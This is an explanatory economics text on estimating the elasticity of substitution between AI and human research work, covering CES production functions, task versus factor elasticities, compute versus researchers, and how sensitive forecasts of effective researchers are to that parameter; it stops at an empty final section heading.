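# Estimating the elasticity of substitution between automated and human research tasks

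## What the elasticity of substitution means in research

The elasticity of substitution (σ) measures how easily one input to production can replace another. The concept goes back to John Hicks's *Theory of Wages* (1932), and economists have mostly applied it to capital and labor. Forecasters of AI progress now apply it to research done partly by AI systems and partly by people, because they want to know how much faster knowledge grows when AI work becomes plentiful but human work stays scarce.

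A team of machine-learning researchers might have two tasks. AI can do the first, writing and running the code for experiments, but we assume it cannot do the second, deciding which experiments are worth running. *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones, 2026) gives an everyday example of this split. Computers invert matrices extremely quickly, but people must still decide which matrix to invert and which hypothesis to test. If the supply of AI work rises tenfold, how much does the team gain?

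Extra coding capacity could be worth nothing if every experiment needs one human decision and the team was already coding everything it had decided on. It could also be worth a great deal, because a team that can run ten times as many experiments can choose them less carefully and still find much of what good judgment would have found. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) describes the same disagreement about a related pair of inputs, computing power for experiments and researchers' thinking. Careful design can reduce the number of experiments needed, but an idea eventually needs a test that uses a lot of computing power. σ measures where a team falls between these extremes.

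### The definition

Call the amount of AI work X, the amount of human work L, and their prices p_X and p_L. Suppose the team gets its research done as cheaply as it can. When AI work becomes one percent cheaper relative to human work, the team uses more of it relative to human work, and σ is the percentage by which that ratio rises:

σ = − d ln(X/L) / d ln(p_X/p_L)

If σ is constant, a tenfold fall in the relative price of AI work multiplies the ratio X/L by 10^σ. With σ at 0.5, the team uses about 3.2 times as much AI work per hour of human work. Since each unit of AI work costs a tenth as much relative to human work, the team's spending on AI relative to people falls to about a third of its earlier level. With σ at 2, the ratio rises a hundredfold and relative spending on AI rises tenfold.

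The elasticity of substitution can be defined without prices, which is useful because an hour spent deciding what to test has no posted price inside a laboratory. *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek, 2023) also defines it in terms of marginal products, the extra output from one more unit of each input. In a competitive market, the ratio of marginal products equals the ratio of prices. Outside a market, the ratio of marginal products still exists but is much harder to observe.

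### The CES function

To get from σ to an amount of research, one needs a production function, a rule that turns quantities of inputs into a quantity of output. The usual choice is the constant-elasticity-of-substitution or CES function, in which σ is the same whatever the mix and quantity of inputs. Kenneth Arrow, Hollis Chenery, Bagicha Minhas and Robert Solow introduced it in 1961, in a paper whose making Biddle (2020), in *The Origins of the CES Production Function*, reconstructs from archives. With two inputs it reads:

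R = [a·X^ρ + (1 − a)·L^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

R is the combined research input the team gets from X and L. The weight a, between zero and one, sets how much AI work counts relative to human work. The exponent ρ (rho) determines the elasticity through σ = 1/(1 − ρ), and many papers report ρ instead of σ. *Helping People Choose Careers in the Age of AI* (2026), for instance, uses ρ values of −1, 0 and 0.8, which correspond to elasticities of 0.5, 1 and 5. A small change in ρ can mean a large change in σ. For example, raising ρ from 0.8 to 0.9 doubles σ from 5 to 10.

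The function has constant returns to scale, so doubling both inputs doubles R. Diminishing returns come only from raising one input while holding the other fixed. The CES form also simplifies by assuming that σ is constant. Trammell and Korinek concede that the real elasticity between capital and labor may be high when one of them is abundant and low when the other is, and may change over time for reasons unrelated to quantities. An estimate from today's mix of AI and human work therefore applies to a mix with a thousand times more AI only if σ really is constant.

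The table gives the answer to the question about the team for five values of σ. Both tasks have equal weight (a = 0.5), and the team starts from X = L = 1, where R equals 1 in every row. The last column assumes that the team pays each input its marginal product.

| σ | ρ | R after 10 times the AI work | R after 100 times | R with unlimited AI work | AI share of cost after 10 times |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
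| 0 (perfect complements) | −∞ | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0% |
| 0.5 | −1 | 1.8 | 1.98 | 2 | 9% |
| 1 (Cobb-Douglas) | 0 | 3.2 | 10 | unlimited | 50% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 4.3 | 30 | unlimited | 76% |
| infinite (perfect substitutes) | 1 | 5.5 | 50.5 | unlimited | 91% |

With perfect complements, R equals the smaller input. For example, if someone has equal numbers of left and right shoes, a tenfold increase in left shoes alone adds no wearable pairs.

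As σ approaches one, the CES formula approaches the Cobb-Douglas function, R = X^a·L^(1−a). (At exactly one, ρ is zero and 1/ρ is undefined.) With equal weights, R = √(X·L), so each tenfold increase in AI work then multiplies R by the square root of ten.

If AI and human work are perfect substitutes, output is their weighted sum. With a weight of one half on each, 10 units of one and 1 unit of the other give an output of 5.5. Each extra unit of AI work adds the same amount to output, however much of it the team already has.

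### Why one is the dividing line

Economists call two inputs gross complements, or "complements" for short, when σ is below one, and gross substitutes, or "substitutes", when it is above one. The dividing line is one because ρ changes sign there. When σ is below one, ρ is negative, and a growing number raised to a negative power shrinks towards zero. As X rises, the AI term in the brackets therefore disappears, leaving only the human term, and R levels off at a ceiling determined by the amount of human work. With σ at 0.5 and equal weights, that ceiling is twice the starting level, and the table shows that a hundredfold increase in X is enough to bring R to 1.98. When σ is above one, ρ is positive, and the AI term and R both grow without limit as X rises.

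Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, describe tasks with σ below one as "weak links". In the version of the formula without weights, if the output of every such task but one is infinite, total output equals the output of the remaining task. When σ is one or below, both inputs are essential, because R falls to zero if either is removed. When σ is 2, the team in the table would still have a quarter of its research input if it lost either all its AI work or all its human work.

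Cost shares also depend on whether σ is above or below one. *Capital-labour substitution and economic growth* (de La Grandville and Solow, 2016) gives the standard proposition that the faster-growing of two inputs gains share in income if σ is above one and loses share if σ is below one, because its price then falls faster than its quantity rises. Trammell and Korinek illustrate this with food, which substitutes poorly for other goods, so people spent a larger part of their income on it when it was scarce. Factory goods substitute well for handmade ones, and people spent a larger part of their income on them as they became plentiful. If σ is exactly one, the shares do not change, so if AI accounts for half of the research budget, it will still account for half however cheap it becomes. A laboratory's spending pattern can therefore show whether its σ is above or below one, even when nobody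 can observe R.

The line at σ = 1 describes what happens as AI work grows without limit, and crossing it makes little difference for moderate increases. With equal weights, tenfold AI work multiplies R by 2.9 if σ is 0.9 and by 3.4 if it is 1.1. The ceiling at 0.9 is 512 times the starting level, so a forecast over a few years might never reach it.

### From research input to new knowledge

R is an input. What the forecaster wants in the end is the growth of knowledge, for which economists use a second equation:

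dA/dt = θ · R^λ · A^φ

A is the level of technology, which in AI research usually means the quality of algorithms, and dA/dt is how fast it rises. θ is a constant that sets the scale. The equation derives from *R&D-Based Models of Economic Growth* (Jones, 1995), which modified an earlier model by Paul Romer because the data contradicted its prediction about how scale affects growth.

The exponent λ (lambda) accounts for duplicated effort. Ten research groups working in parallel will partly pursue the same ideas, so ten times the research input brings less than ten times the progress, and λ is below one. Trammell and Korinek also allow λ to be above one, for the case in which researchers make each other more productive. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) uses a λ of 0.75, which means that multiplying R by ten makes progress 5.6 times faster.

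φ (phi) stands for the effect of what people already know. Dividing the equation by A gives the growth rate, which depends on A^(φ−1). If φ is below one, a constant research effort therefore yields a falling growth rate: ideas are getting harder to find. Between zero and one, old knowledge still helps in making new discoveries, only less and less. Below zero it makes even the absolute gains smaller, since the easy discoveries are gone. Trammell and Korinek cite an estimate by Nicholas Bloom and colleagues of about −2 for the economy at large. Some papers write the exponent as 1 − β, so that φ = 1 − β. The β of 2.4 in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* is thus a φ of −1.4, and on that value, with λ at three quarters, each doubling of A requires about nine times the research input merely to keep the growth rate where it was.

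The CES function combines the inputs that make up R. These inputs are research compute and cognitive labor in Whitfill and Wu, capital and labor in Trammell and Korinek, and AI work and human work spread over many research tasks in Tadepalli (2026), *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*. σ determines how much R the available mix of AI and people amounts to, λ determines how much faster progress becomes, and φ determines how long the gain lasts. Suppose λ is three quarters, φ is −1.4, and AI work increases tenfold, as in the team's example. If σ is 0.5, progress becomes 1.6 times as fast, and the growth rate returns to its old level once A has risen by about a fifth. If AI and human work are perfect substitutes, progress becomes 3.6 times as fast, and the gain lasts until A has risen by 70 percent. These values of λ and φ describe whole economies, and they may well differ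 for AI research.

### Effective researchers

The natural unit for R is people. The number of effective researchers is the number of human researchers who, without AI, would produce the same research output as the actual mix of people and AI.

Tadepalli's model delivers R in this unit directly. Research in it consists of many equally weighted tasks, of which AI can do a fraction α. AI work, counted in researcher-equivalents, spreads evenly over that fraction, so each automated task receives X/α, while people concentrate on the rest and give each remaining task L/(1 − α). Adding up the automated tasks gives α·(X/α)^ρ, which equals α^(1/σ)·X^ρ because 1 − ρ is 1/σ. The human tasks work the same way, and the result is a CES function whose weights depend on σ:

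R = [α^(1/σ)·X^ρ + (1 − α)^(1/σ)·L^ρ]^(1/ρ)

Suppose a team has 100 researchers, and AI can do half of their tasks and supplies the work of 100 researchers on that half. Everyone moves to the human half, so each half now gets the work of 100 researchers instead of 50, and the team counts as 200 effective researchers whatever σ is. σ begins to matter only when AI work grows beyond that point, because the two halves are then unequally supplied. If AI supplies the work of 1,000 researchers, the team amounts to 200 effective researchers with σ at zero, 364 at 0.5, 632 at one and 1,100 with perfect substitutes. These figures assume that people who used to do the automated tasks, such as writing code, are just as good at the remaining ones, such as deciding what to test. If they aren't and leave the team, the figure for σ at zero stays at 100, and the team's only gain from automation is a smaller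 payroll.

Many projections skip the CES step and add AI researchers to human ones, which assumes they are perfect substitutes. Tadepalli objects that enough first-year computer science students would then do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. This is a good objection, but the task model still treats AI and people as perfect substitutes within each automated task, so quantity still makes up for quality there. Tadepalli acknowledges this and finds the assumption easier to accept for a single task than for research as a whole. That seems right for writing a test script, but less obviously so for choosing a research direction.

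σ and λ are easy to confuse in practice, since both make a tenfold increase in AI work yield less than tenfold progress. Suppose a laboratory sees ten times the AI work speed its progress 1.6 times while its staff stays the same size. An elasticity of 0.5 with λ at 0.75 would produce that, and so would an elasticity of one with λ at 0.39. The two accounts come apart only when the human input changes as well: double the staff and the AI work together, and R doubles whatever σ is, so that any shortfall in progress belongs to λ, or to φ if enough time has passed for ideas to have become harder to find.

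## Deciding which elasticity to measure

In the two-task team, AI did all the coding and people made all the decisions about what to test, so the elasticity between AI and human work was also the elasticity between the two tasks. In a real laboratory, people can write code too, and experiments need computing power of their own. σ can then mean any of four different elasticities, and it is not always clear which one a model uses. *GATE* (2025), a growth model of AI automation from the research organisation Epoch AI, lets users set the "strength of complementarity between AI and human inputs". That label could describe an elasticity within a single task or one between tasks.

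### Four elasticities under one name

When an AI system and a person can both do a task, such as writing a test script, *AI, Automation, and Fiscal Pressure* (2026) treats them as perfect substitutes, as Tadepalli's model does. The within-task elasticity is then infinite, and whichever is cheaper does the whole task. This elasticity is the right one for predicting who will do a given task, but it is misleading when applied to labor as a whole. *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (2026) models an economy with automation capital and longer lives. Treating that capital as a perfect substitute for all labor implies an elasticity far above existing estimates, and it reverses the predicted direction of the effects on wages and fertility.

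The head of a laboratory with unlimited code needs to know how far extra code can make up for experiments that nobody has had time to design. That depends on the task elasticity, the σ between different research tasks with the set of automated tasks held fixed. It determines the ceiling on research output. *Uplift is insensitive to σ, assuming ~8× code output*, by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, uses an elasticity of this kind between coding and the rest of a researcher's work. Coding and experimental design can be strong complements even while AI replaces every programmer, so a low task elasticity does not show that AI and researchers work best side by side.

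Research also depends on compute, the computing power that runs experiments. The elasticity of substitution between compute and researchers measures how well more or better thinking can replace experiments that a laboratory lacks the compute to run. *Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D* (2022) assumes an elasticity of one between compute and scientists, then tests that assumption against data. If the elasticity is low, a laboratory could replace all its scientists with AI and still progress slowly because it lacked compute.

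Economists who work from national statistics usually have data only on R&D capital and R&D labor, where capital can include buildings and instruments as well as computers. *Progress in Artificial Intelligence and its Determinants* (2025) measures labor as the number of people in occupations relevant to AI research. It combines capital and labor in a Cobb-Douglas function, which assumes that σ is one. The elasticity between R&D capital and R&D labor is useful for studying how research budgets shift when equipment gets cheaper. It is a poor guide to substitution between AI and human researchers, because hardly any of the equipment in past data could do a researcher's thinking.

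Elasticities between broad inputs, such as capital and labor or research compute and researchers, are factor elasticities. Most published estimates are factor elasticities, but the ceiling depends on the task elasticity, so a forecaster needs to know how to infer the task elasticity from a factor elasticity.

### From tasks to capital and labor

Jones and Tonetti start from a continuum of tasks, all of which a sector needs in order to produce its output Y:

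Y = Z·[∫ Y_i^ρ di]^(1/ρ), with Y_i = ψ_Ki·K_i + ψ_Li·L_i

K_i and L_i are the capital and labor used on task i, and the ψ terms are their productivities on that task. Jones and Tonetti also include in ψ the weights that make some tasks matter more than others. Z covers all other improvements. Capital and labor are perfect substitutes within a task because their contributions add up. Jones and Tonetti assume that σ, the elasticity of substitution between tasks, is below one, so tasks are complements. The task model therefore allows both substitution and complementarity, while an ordinary CES function of capital and labor has to treat the two inputs as either substitutes or complements.

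To produce cheaply, a firm gives each task to capital if ψ_Ki/r is at least ψ_Li/w, where r is the price of capital and w the wage, and to labor otherwise. This splits the tasks into two sets. The firm then spreads its capital over one set and its labor over the other so that the last unit of each earns the same return on every task it serves. Proposition 1 in the paper states that output then takes the form

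Y = [(E_K·K)^ρ + (E_L·L)^ρ]^(1/ρ)

Here K and L are total capital and total labor. E_K and E_L measure how effective each is, and Jones and Tonetti write them as B and A. The formula looks like the CES function from the two-task team, with the task elasticity σ as the elasticity between capital and labor, but E_K and E_L depend on which tasks are automated. If every productivity is one, Z is one and σ is 0.5, then E_K is 1/α² and E_L is 1/(1 − α)², where α is the automated share. Raising α from 0.5 to 0.6 lowers E_K from 4 to 2.8, because the same machines must cover more tasks, and raises E_L from 4 to 6.25, because people can concentrate on fewer. Tadepalli's formula for effective researchers is this equal-productivity case, with AI work in place of capital.

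### Why a factor elasticity is an upper bound

When the price of capital changes, the firm also reconsiders which tasks to automate. With nearly equal productivities, Proposition 1 implies that the cheapest mix is

K/L = [α/(1 − α)]·(w/r)^σ

Suppose that α is 0.5, σ is 0.5 and the relative price of capital halves. If the automated tasks stay the same, K/L rises by a factor of 1.41, and an economist estimates an elasticity of 0.5. If the lower price also makes it worth automating another tenth of all tasks, α/(1 − α) rises from 1 to 1.5 and K/L rises by a factor of 2.1. The economist then estimates an elasticity of about 1.1 and concludes that capital and labor are substitutes, although σ is still 0.5 and the tasks are still complements.

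Cheaper capital can only add tasks to the automated set, and this second effect raises the measured elasticity. The factor elasticity therefore equals the task elasticity if the set stays fixed and exceeds it otherwise. Jones and Tonetti rely on this when they set σ at 0.3, at the low end of the capital-labor estimates they cite.

A factor elasticity of 0.5 therefore implies that the task elasticity is also below one, while a factor elasticity of 2 is consistent with a task elasticity above or below one. The two elasticities can differ greatly. In Tadepalli's model, once α exceeds X/(L + X), there is so little AI work per task that people return to automated tasks. Research capacity is then L + X, so AI and people are perfect substitutes at the margin, whatever the value of σ. With 100 researchers and AI work equal to that of 1,000 more, this happens when AI can do more than 91 percent of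 tasks. *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (2024) derives the same result for a whole economy, with a threshold that depends only on the relative amounts of capital and labor.

A falling cost share for the input that becomes cheaper also indicates complements only if the set of automated tasks stays fixed. In the example just given, halving the price of capital cuts spending on capital relative to labor by 29 percent if the set is fixed, but raises it by 6 percent if the set can grow. *Data-Driven Automation* (2026) finds such a rise in its own model, where the spread of automation outweighs the decline in cheaper tasks' share of spending, even though tasks are complements.

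The factor elasticity is also unlikely to stay constant. *AI and Scale* (2026) models computer vision, where a firm pays a fixed cost to train a system and a small cost each time it runs. When the model is calibrated to American data for 2023, the elasticity between labor and AI starts above one and falls below one as automation spreads, so labor's share of income first falls and then recovers. Based on the formula for K/L, we would expect a similar fall in the elasticity once few tasks remain near the switching point, though the fixed costs also affect its path. An estimate from the early years of adoption could therefore be above one even if the elasticity in later years is below one.

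The upper-bound argument assumes that capital and labor compete for the same tasks. If each task needed them in fixed proportions, cheaper capital could only shift activity towards capital-heavy tasks, and the factor elasticity would be lower than the task elasticity. Research compute and researchers are closer to this fixed-proportions case, since an experiment needs both researchers to design it and chips to run it. The bound is reasonable for AI workers and people, but applying it to research compute requires further argument.

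### Task lists and time spans

The task elasticity also depends on how the tasks are listed. METR's division into coding and everything else is about as coarse as possible, and a finer list can raise or lower σ. Splitting coding into writing a function and testing it would give two tasks that hardly substitute for each other, while splitting it into analyses that answer the same question by different methods would give near-perfect substitutes. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) sets the elasticity between the steps of one particular workflow at zero, because every step has to happen before there is any output. Coarser groups allow some substitution because researchers can change their method, for example by running many crude experiments instead of a few careful ones.

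AI can change the list of tasks in a job. Demirer and colleagues describe a data scientist who defines a question, fetches data, builds an analysis, drafts a report and presents it. If AI does the middle three steps and the data scientist checks only the report, five tasks have become three, and an elasticity estimated on the old list no longer describes the job. AI may even keep a step that a person would do faster on its own, because handing that step back would require an extra check. In one of their examples, chaining three steps takes 15.6 units of working time, while assigning each step separately to whoever does it in less time takes 35.4. Jones and Tonetti's model assigns tasks one by one, so its rule would miss that saving.

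A long-run elasticity will normally be higher than a short-run one, because firms find more ways to adjust over time. Demirer and colleagues define the short run as the period in which a firm takes jobs and wages as given and chooses only where to use AI. In the long run, the firm also redesigns the jobs. *Automation Experiments and Inequality* (2025) reports that most automation experiments keep tasks and skills fixed to isolate the effect of the technology, so they are informative about the short run. The adjustment may also be sudden. In one example from Demirer and colleagues, a small improvement in AI quality saves little until quality reaches about 0.92 on a scale from zero to one. At that point the firm reorganizes its work, and the marginal saving rises from 4.7 to 134. A trial that ended just before then would show AI replacing very little human work, which might be adequate for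 a six-month forecast but not for a ten-year one.

### Fixed proportions in each firm, substitution in the economy

The level of measurement also matters, because an economy can show substitution even if no firm in it substitutes one input for another. In the model of Demirer and colleagues, a firm needs fixed amounts of manual labor and "AI management labor", the human work of checking what AI has produced, per unit of output. Firms organize their work identically and then discover how effectively they can use AI, measured by q, which has a maximum of one. A firm with a lower q needs more checking per unit of output because more of the AI's attempts fail.

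A firm produces only if its revenue covers its wages. Suppose manual labor takes half of revenue, and checking would take another 40 percent at a q of one. The firm breaks even at a q of 0.8. If the wage for checking falls by a quarter, the break-even point drops to 0.6, and firms between the two levels start producing. A firm at 0.6 needs a third more checking per unit of output than one at 0.8, so the economy as a whole now uses more checking per hour of manual labor, even though no firm has changed its own proportions.

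Hendrik Houthakker showed in 1955 that firms using inputs in fixed proportions can add up to a Cobb-Douglas production function, and Demirer and colleagues use a later extension of his method to reach a CES function of AI management labor, manual labor and capital. They assume that ρ is negative, which puts σ below one, and then derive how output must be distributed over q for the sum to take the CES form. A suitable distribution exists for any negative ρ. Because they assume the sign of ρ, their result is not evidence that AI and human work are complements.

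Their function has two further limits. Both kinds of labor in it are human, so its σ is none of the four elasticities above. And since every firm needs the same manual labor per unit of output, the ratio of manual labor to output never changes. They therefore restrict the function to the one path of input combinations that this allows. It would hold more generally only if firms differed in at least two of their requirements. The mechanism is still a reason for caution about estimates from a group of AI companies, since part of the substitution in such data may come from some companies growing faster than others, and a single laboratory that has run out of chips cannot substitute in that way.

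### Inference compute and research compute

The same chip can run an experiment or an AI worker, so "the elasticity between compute and researchers" can mean two very different things. Whitfill and Wu divide a company's computing power into training compute, which produces the final models, inference compute, which runs them, and research compute. Inference compute enters their model as extra researchers. If H is the number of people, A the quality of algorithms, K_inf the inference compute and c the compute that one AI researcher needs, total cognitive labor is

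L = H + A·K_inf/c

Research compute remains a separate input. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) describes earlier forecasts that also separate "automation compute" from "experiment compute". Tadepalli includes only inference compute, and warns that his model therefore cannot show whether a shortage of experiments would hold back AI progress.

An example shows what happens when someone confuses these elasticities. Suppose an AI laboratory has 100 researchers and a fixed stock of chips, all of which run experiments. A new AI system can do everything the researchers do, and the whole stock of chips could run enough AI workers to equal 1,000 researchers. The elasticity between AI and people within cognitive labor is therefore infinite. Suppose also that the elasticity between research compute and cognitive labor is 0.5, with equal weights on the two inputs. (Of Whitfill and Wu's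 two estimates of this elasticity, one is above one and the other is below.) The table shows what the laboratory gains by moving chips from experiments to AI workers, with every quantity starting at 1.

| Chips moved to AI workers | Research compute | Cognitive labor | Research input, σ = 0.5 | Research input if σ were infinite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 16% | 0.84 | 2.6 | 1.27 | 1.72 |
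| 50% | 0.5 | 6 | 0.92 | 3.25 |
| 100% | 0 | 11 | 0 | 5.5 |

The best choice is to move about a sixth of the chips, which raises research input by 27 percent. A manager who concluded that chips and researchers are substitutes because chips can replace researchers would use the last column and move every chip. Research would then stop, because even eleven times as much thinking is useless without experiments.

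The example assumes that AI can do all of the researchers' tasks. If it can do only half of them, and the task elasticity is 0.5, the 16 percent of chips yields 2.5 times the original cognitive labor instead of 2.6, and research input is 1.25 instead of 1.27. Raising the elasticity between research compute and cognitive labor from 0.5 to 2 would raise research input to 1.60. This laboratory therefore has more to learn from measuring that elasticity than from measuring the task elasticity. If chips were plentiful and the AI could do only a few tasks, measuring the task elasticity would be the priority.

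## Working out how much a projection depends on the elasticity

Before estimating the task elasticity, a forecaster should find out how precise the estimate needs to be. The way to do this is to run the same projection with several values of σ and compare the results. If they barely differ, a rough guess will do. If they differ a hundredfold, even a careful estimate may be too vague to be useful. The formula for effective researchers is enough for this test:

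R = [α^(1/σ)·X^((σ−1)/σ) + (1 − α)^(1/σ)·L^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

As before, L is the number of human researchers, X is AI work in researcher-equivalents, and α is the share of research tasks that AI can do. The first term in the brackets represents the automated tasks, and the second represents the tasks that people still do. The exponent (σ − 1)/σ, elsewhere called ρ, determines how quickly extra work on one group of tasks loses value when the other group gets none. The outer exponent converts the sum back into a number of researchers.

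### One laboratory at five elasticities

Suppose a laboratory has 1,000 researchers and AI can do half of their tasks. If the AI does as much work as another 1,000 researchers, both halves get the same amount of work, and the laboratory has 2,000 effective researchers whatever σ is. With less AI work, some people do automated tasks and R is simply L + X, so σ still doesn't matter. The table shows effective researchers, to three significant figures, as AI work grows from the equivalent of 1,000 researchers. The last column gives the range of σ for which the result stays within a factor of two of the result at σ = 1.

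| AI work (X) | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.9 | σ = 1 | σ = 1.1 | σ = 2 | Range of σ within a factor of two |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 2,000 | 2,000 | 2,000 | 2,000 | 2,000 | any |
| 10,000 | 3,640 | 5,880 | 6,320 | 6,720 | 8,660 | above 0.41 |
| 100,000 | 3,960 | 14,900 | 20,000 | 25,400 | 60,500 | 0.78 to 1.39 |
| 1,000,000 | 4,000 | 33,100 | 63,200 | 108,000 | 532,000 | 0.89 to 1.14 |
| unlimited | 4,000 | 1,024,000 | unlimited | unlimited | unlimited | – |

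With ten times as much AI work as human work, an elasticity of 2 gives 2.4 times as many effective researchers as an elasticity of 0.5. With a thousand times as much AI work, it gives 133 times as many. A forecaster who expects the tenfold case and can tolerate an error of a factor of two needs to know little beyond the fact that the elasticity is not very low. For the same tolerance in the thousandfold case, the forecaster needs to know the elasticity to within about 0.1, and it is difficult to estimate any economic parameter that precisely.

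The requirement tightens quickly because the effect of an error in σ grows with the square of the logarithm of the imbalance. For σ near one, the result differs from the Cobb-Douglas result by a factor of roughly

exp[(ρ/2)·α·(1 − α)·D²]

where D is the natural logarithm of the work each automated task gets divided by the work each human task gets. Going from ten times as much AI work to a thousand times as much triples D, so the same small error in σ has nine times the effect on the logarithm of R.

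Even with a million researcher-equivalents of AI work, the number of effective researchers changes smoothly as σ passes 1. The laboratory has about 59,500 if σ is 0.99 and about 67,100 if it is 1.01, and the ceiling at 0.99 is about 10^33. A forecaster would therefore learn little about the next ten years from a study that shows only that σ is below one, and would learn more from a study that put σ between 0.4 and 0.6.

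Published values span a much wider range. Tadepalli, who writes that no estimate of this σ exists, uses 0.61 and tests values from 0 to 0.83. With a million researcher-equivalents of AI work, his central value gives the laboratory 5,800 effective researchers, and the values he tests give 2,000 to 20,400. Whitfill and Wu estimate a different elasticity, between research compute and researchers, and get 2.58 or −0.10 depending on how they measure compute. A true elasticity cannot be negative here, and the −0.10 estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If the task elasticity were equally uncertain, the laboratory could have anywhere from 2,000 to 660,000 effective researchers.

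### The ceiling and the automated share

When σ is below one, the AI term disappears as AI work grows without limit, which leaves only the human term:

R → [(1 − α)^(1/σ)·L^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

Multiplying the exponents leaves L to the power of one and 1 − α to the power of 1/(σ − 1), so the ceiling is

L·(1 − α)^(−1/(1−σ))

Tadepalli also proves that R cannot exceed this ceiling or L + X, so the smaller of the two is a quick upper limit for any projection with σ below one. When a company quotes a very large number for its AI workforce, a forecaster learns only about L + X, and the ceiling may be far lower.

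The next table gives the ceiling as a multiple of the number of human researchers. The last column covers the case where people whose tasks AI takes over cannot do any of the remaining tasks.

| Automated share (α) | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.7 | σ = 0.5, people cannot move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 1.5 | 1.8 | 2.6 | 1.3 |
| 50% | 2.7 | 4 | 10 | 2 |
| 75% | 7.2 | 16 | 102 | 4 |
| 90% | 27 | 100 | 2,154 | 10 |

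The automated share can matter as much as σ. When AI can do half the tasks, raising σ from 0.5 to 0.7 lifts the ceiling from 4 to 10 times the number of researchers. Raising the automated share to a little over two thirds, with σ still at 0.5, has the same effect. If the share reaches 90 percent at σ = 0.5, the ceiling is 100 times the number of researchers. With a million researcher-equivalents of AI work, the laboratory then has 92,500 effective researchers, more than it would have at σ = 1 with half its tasks automated.

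A high automated share also makes σ less important. At 90 percent, moving from σ = 0.5 to σ = 2 multiplies the result by about 10 instead of 133, because few human tasks remain to limit output. This agrees with Charles Jones's claim that faster growth requires automating the vast majority of weak links. But a higher share helps only if there is enough AI work to cover the additional tasks. When X is only 1,000, the laboratory has 2,000 effective researchers whether AI can do 50 or 90 percent of its tasks.

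The automated share is also hard to observe. Tadepalli points out that nobody has a complete list of AI research tasks. The closest he found is a catalogue of 378 categories of research work at the AI company Anthropic, weighted by staff time, but Anthropic published only aggregate results from it. A forecaster with limited time may learn more from improving such a list than from narrowing the range of σ.

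### When people cannot change tasks

For σ = 0.5 and half the tasks automated, the ceiling of four times the number of researchers is the product of two doublings. People who used to do the automated tasks move to the remaining ones, which doubles the work on each remaining task. Unlimited AI work on the automated half then doubles output again. In general, moving people contributes a factor of 1/(1 − α) to the ceiling, and unlimited AI work contributes a factor of (1 − α)^(−σ/(1−σ)).

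If programmers cannot design experiments, the laboratory loses the gain from moving them to that work. Its ceiling falls from 4 to 2 times the original number of researchers if AI can do half the tasks, and from 100 to 10 times if AI can do 90 percent. If half of the programmers can move, the ceiling with half the tasks automated is 3 times the original number. The gain is smaller if the people who move are worse at their new tasks than those already doing them.

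A talk by Northwestern University economist Benjamin Jones (2026), *AI in Research & Development*, covers both cases. He imagines a cancer research problem in which half the tasks become infinitely productive and the other half keep a productivity of one. With σ at 0.5, total productivity is the harmonic mean of one and infinity, which is two. That is the most it can reach if people don't move between tasks. Earlier in the talk, he explains that automation lets people concentrate on fewer tasks and get more of them done. Adding that effect to his example would raise total productivity from two to four.

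Whether people can move between tasks affects the projection well before it reaches the ceiling. With 10,000 researcher-equivalents of AI work and σ = 0.5, the laboratory has 3,640 effective researchers if everyone can move and 1,900 if nobody can. That difference is nearly as large as the difference between σ = 0.5 and σ = 2 at the same level of AI work. Whether people can move is also easier for a laboratory to find out than σ, because it can look at what its programmers do once AI writes most of the code.

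### A fixed budget instead of a fixed staff

Laboratories can hire people as well as reassign them. *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* (Jones, 2025) examines how much faster research progresses per dollar when a laboratory can divide a fixed budget between machines and people. The research outcome can be as narrow as the structure of one protein or as broad as productivity across an economy.

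Benjamin Jones's answer depends on the share of tasks machines can do, how productive they are at those tasks, and the strength of bottlenecks between tasks. In his model, people can do every task equally well, while machines can do only some, and may be much better at one than at another. As in Charles Jones and Tonetti's model, each task goes to whichever does it more cheaply. The strength of bottlenecks is set by an exponent θ, which is the same as ρ. He mainly uses θ = −1, so σ is 0.5, and sometimes θ = −1/2, so σ is 0.67. He bases θ = −1 on earlier work with Mohammad Ahmadpoor, which estimated how different people's inputs combine in research, not how machines and people combine.

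For small improvements, σ drops out. If machines account for a third of research spending, making them one percent more productive speeds up progress by about a third of a percent, whatever σ is. For an unlimited improvement, progress speeds up by a factor of

(1 − s)^(−1/(1−σ))

where s is the share of spending on machines before the improvement. This is the ceiling formula with a spending share in place of the automated share. A forecaster can look up a spending share in a laboratory's accounts, which makes this version easier to use.

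American and OECD data put labor at about two thirds of research spending, so s is about a third. With σ at 0.5, infinitely productive machines would speed up progress by a factor of 2.25. Part of this gain comes from using the money saved on machines to hire more people, and without that hiring the factor would be 1.5. Non-labor spending also includes buildings, telescopes and centrifuges, which better AI does not replace. If AI can do only half of the non-labor tasks, Benjamin Jones calculates that the maximum factor falls from 2.25 to 1.44.

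Having machines take over more human tasks has a much larger effect. If infinitely productive machines also took over a quarter of the tasks people do now, progress would be 4 times as fast, and if they took over 90 percent, it would be 225 times as fast. To make progress ten times as fast with σ at 0.5, machines must take over at least about half of the human tasks, however productive they are. If they took over 60 percent, they would need to become roughly a hundred times more productive, and at 80 percent, about ten times. With σ at 0.67, the minimum share falls to about 30 percent, so the threshold depends heavily on the value of σ, which Benjamin Jones takes from a different setting.

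He offers another argument for a low σ. Computers can run in seconds a regression that would take a person a lifetime by hand, yet economics has not sped up nearly as much. This is strong evidence against an elasticity of 2. At that elasticity, if regressions once took 5 percent of research spending and became a million times more productive, economics would be progressing about 50,000 times faster. The argument is much weaker against an elasticity of one. The same improvement would then only double the rate of progress, compared with an 11 percent increase at σ = 0.5, and nobody measures progress in economics well enough to tell the two apart. The argument is stronger if regressions took a larger share of spending. At 20 percent, an elasticity of one would imply a sixteenfold speed-up, which economists would surely have noticed.

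### Rerunning a projection with an elasticity of 0.5

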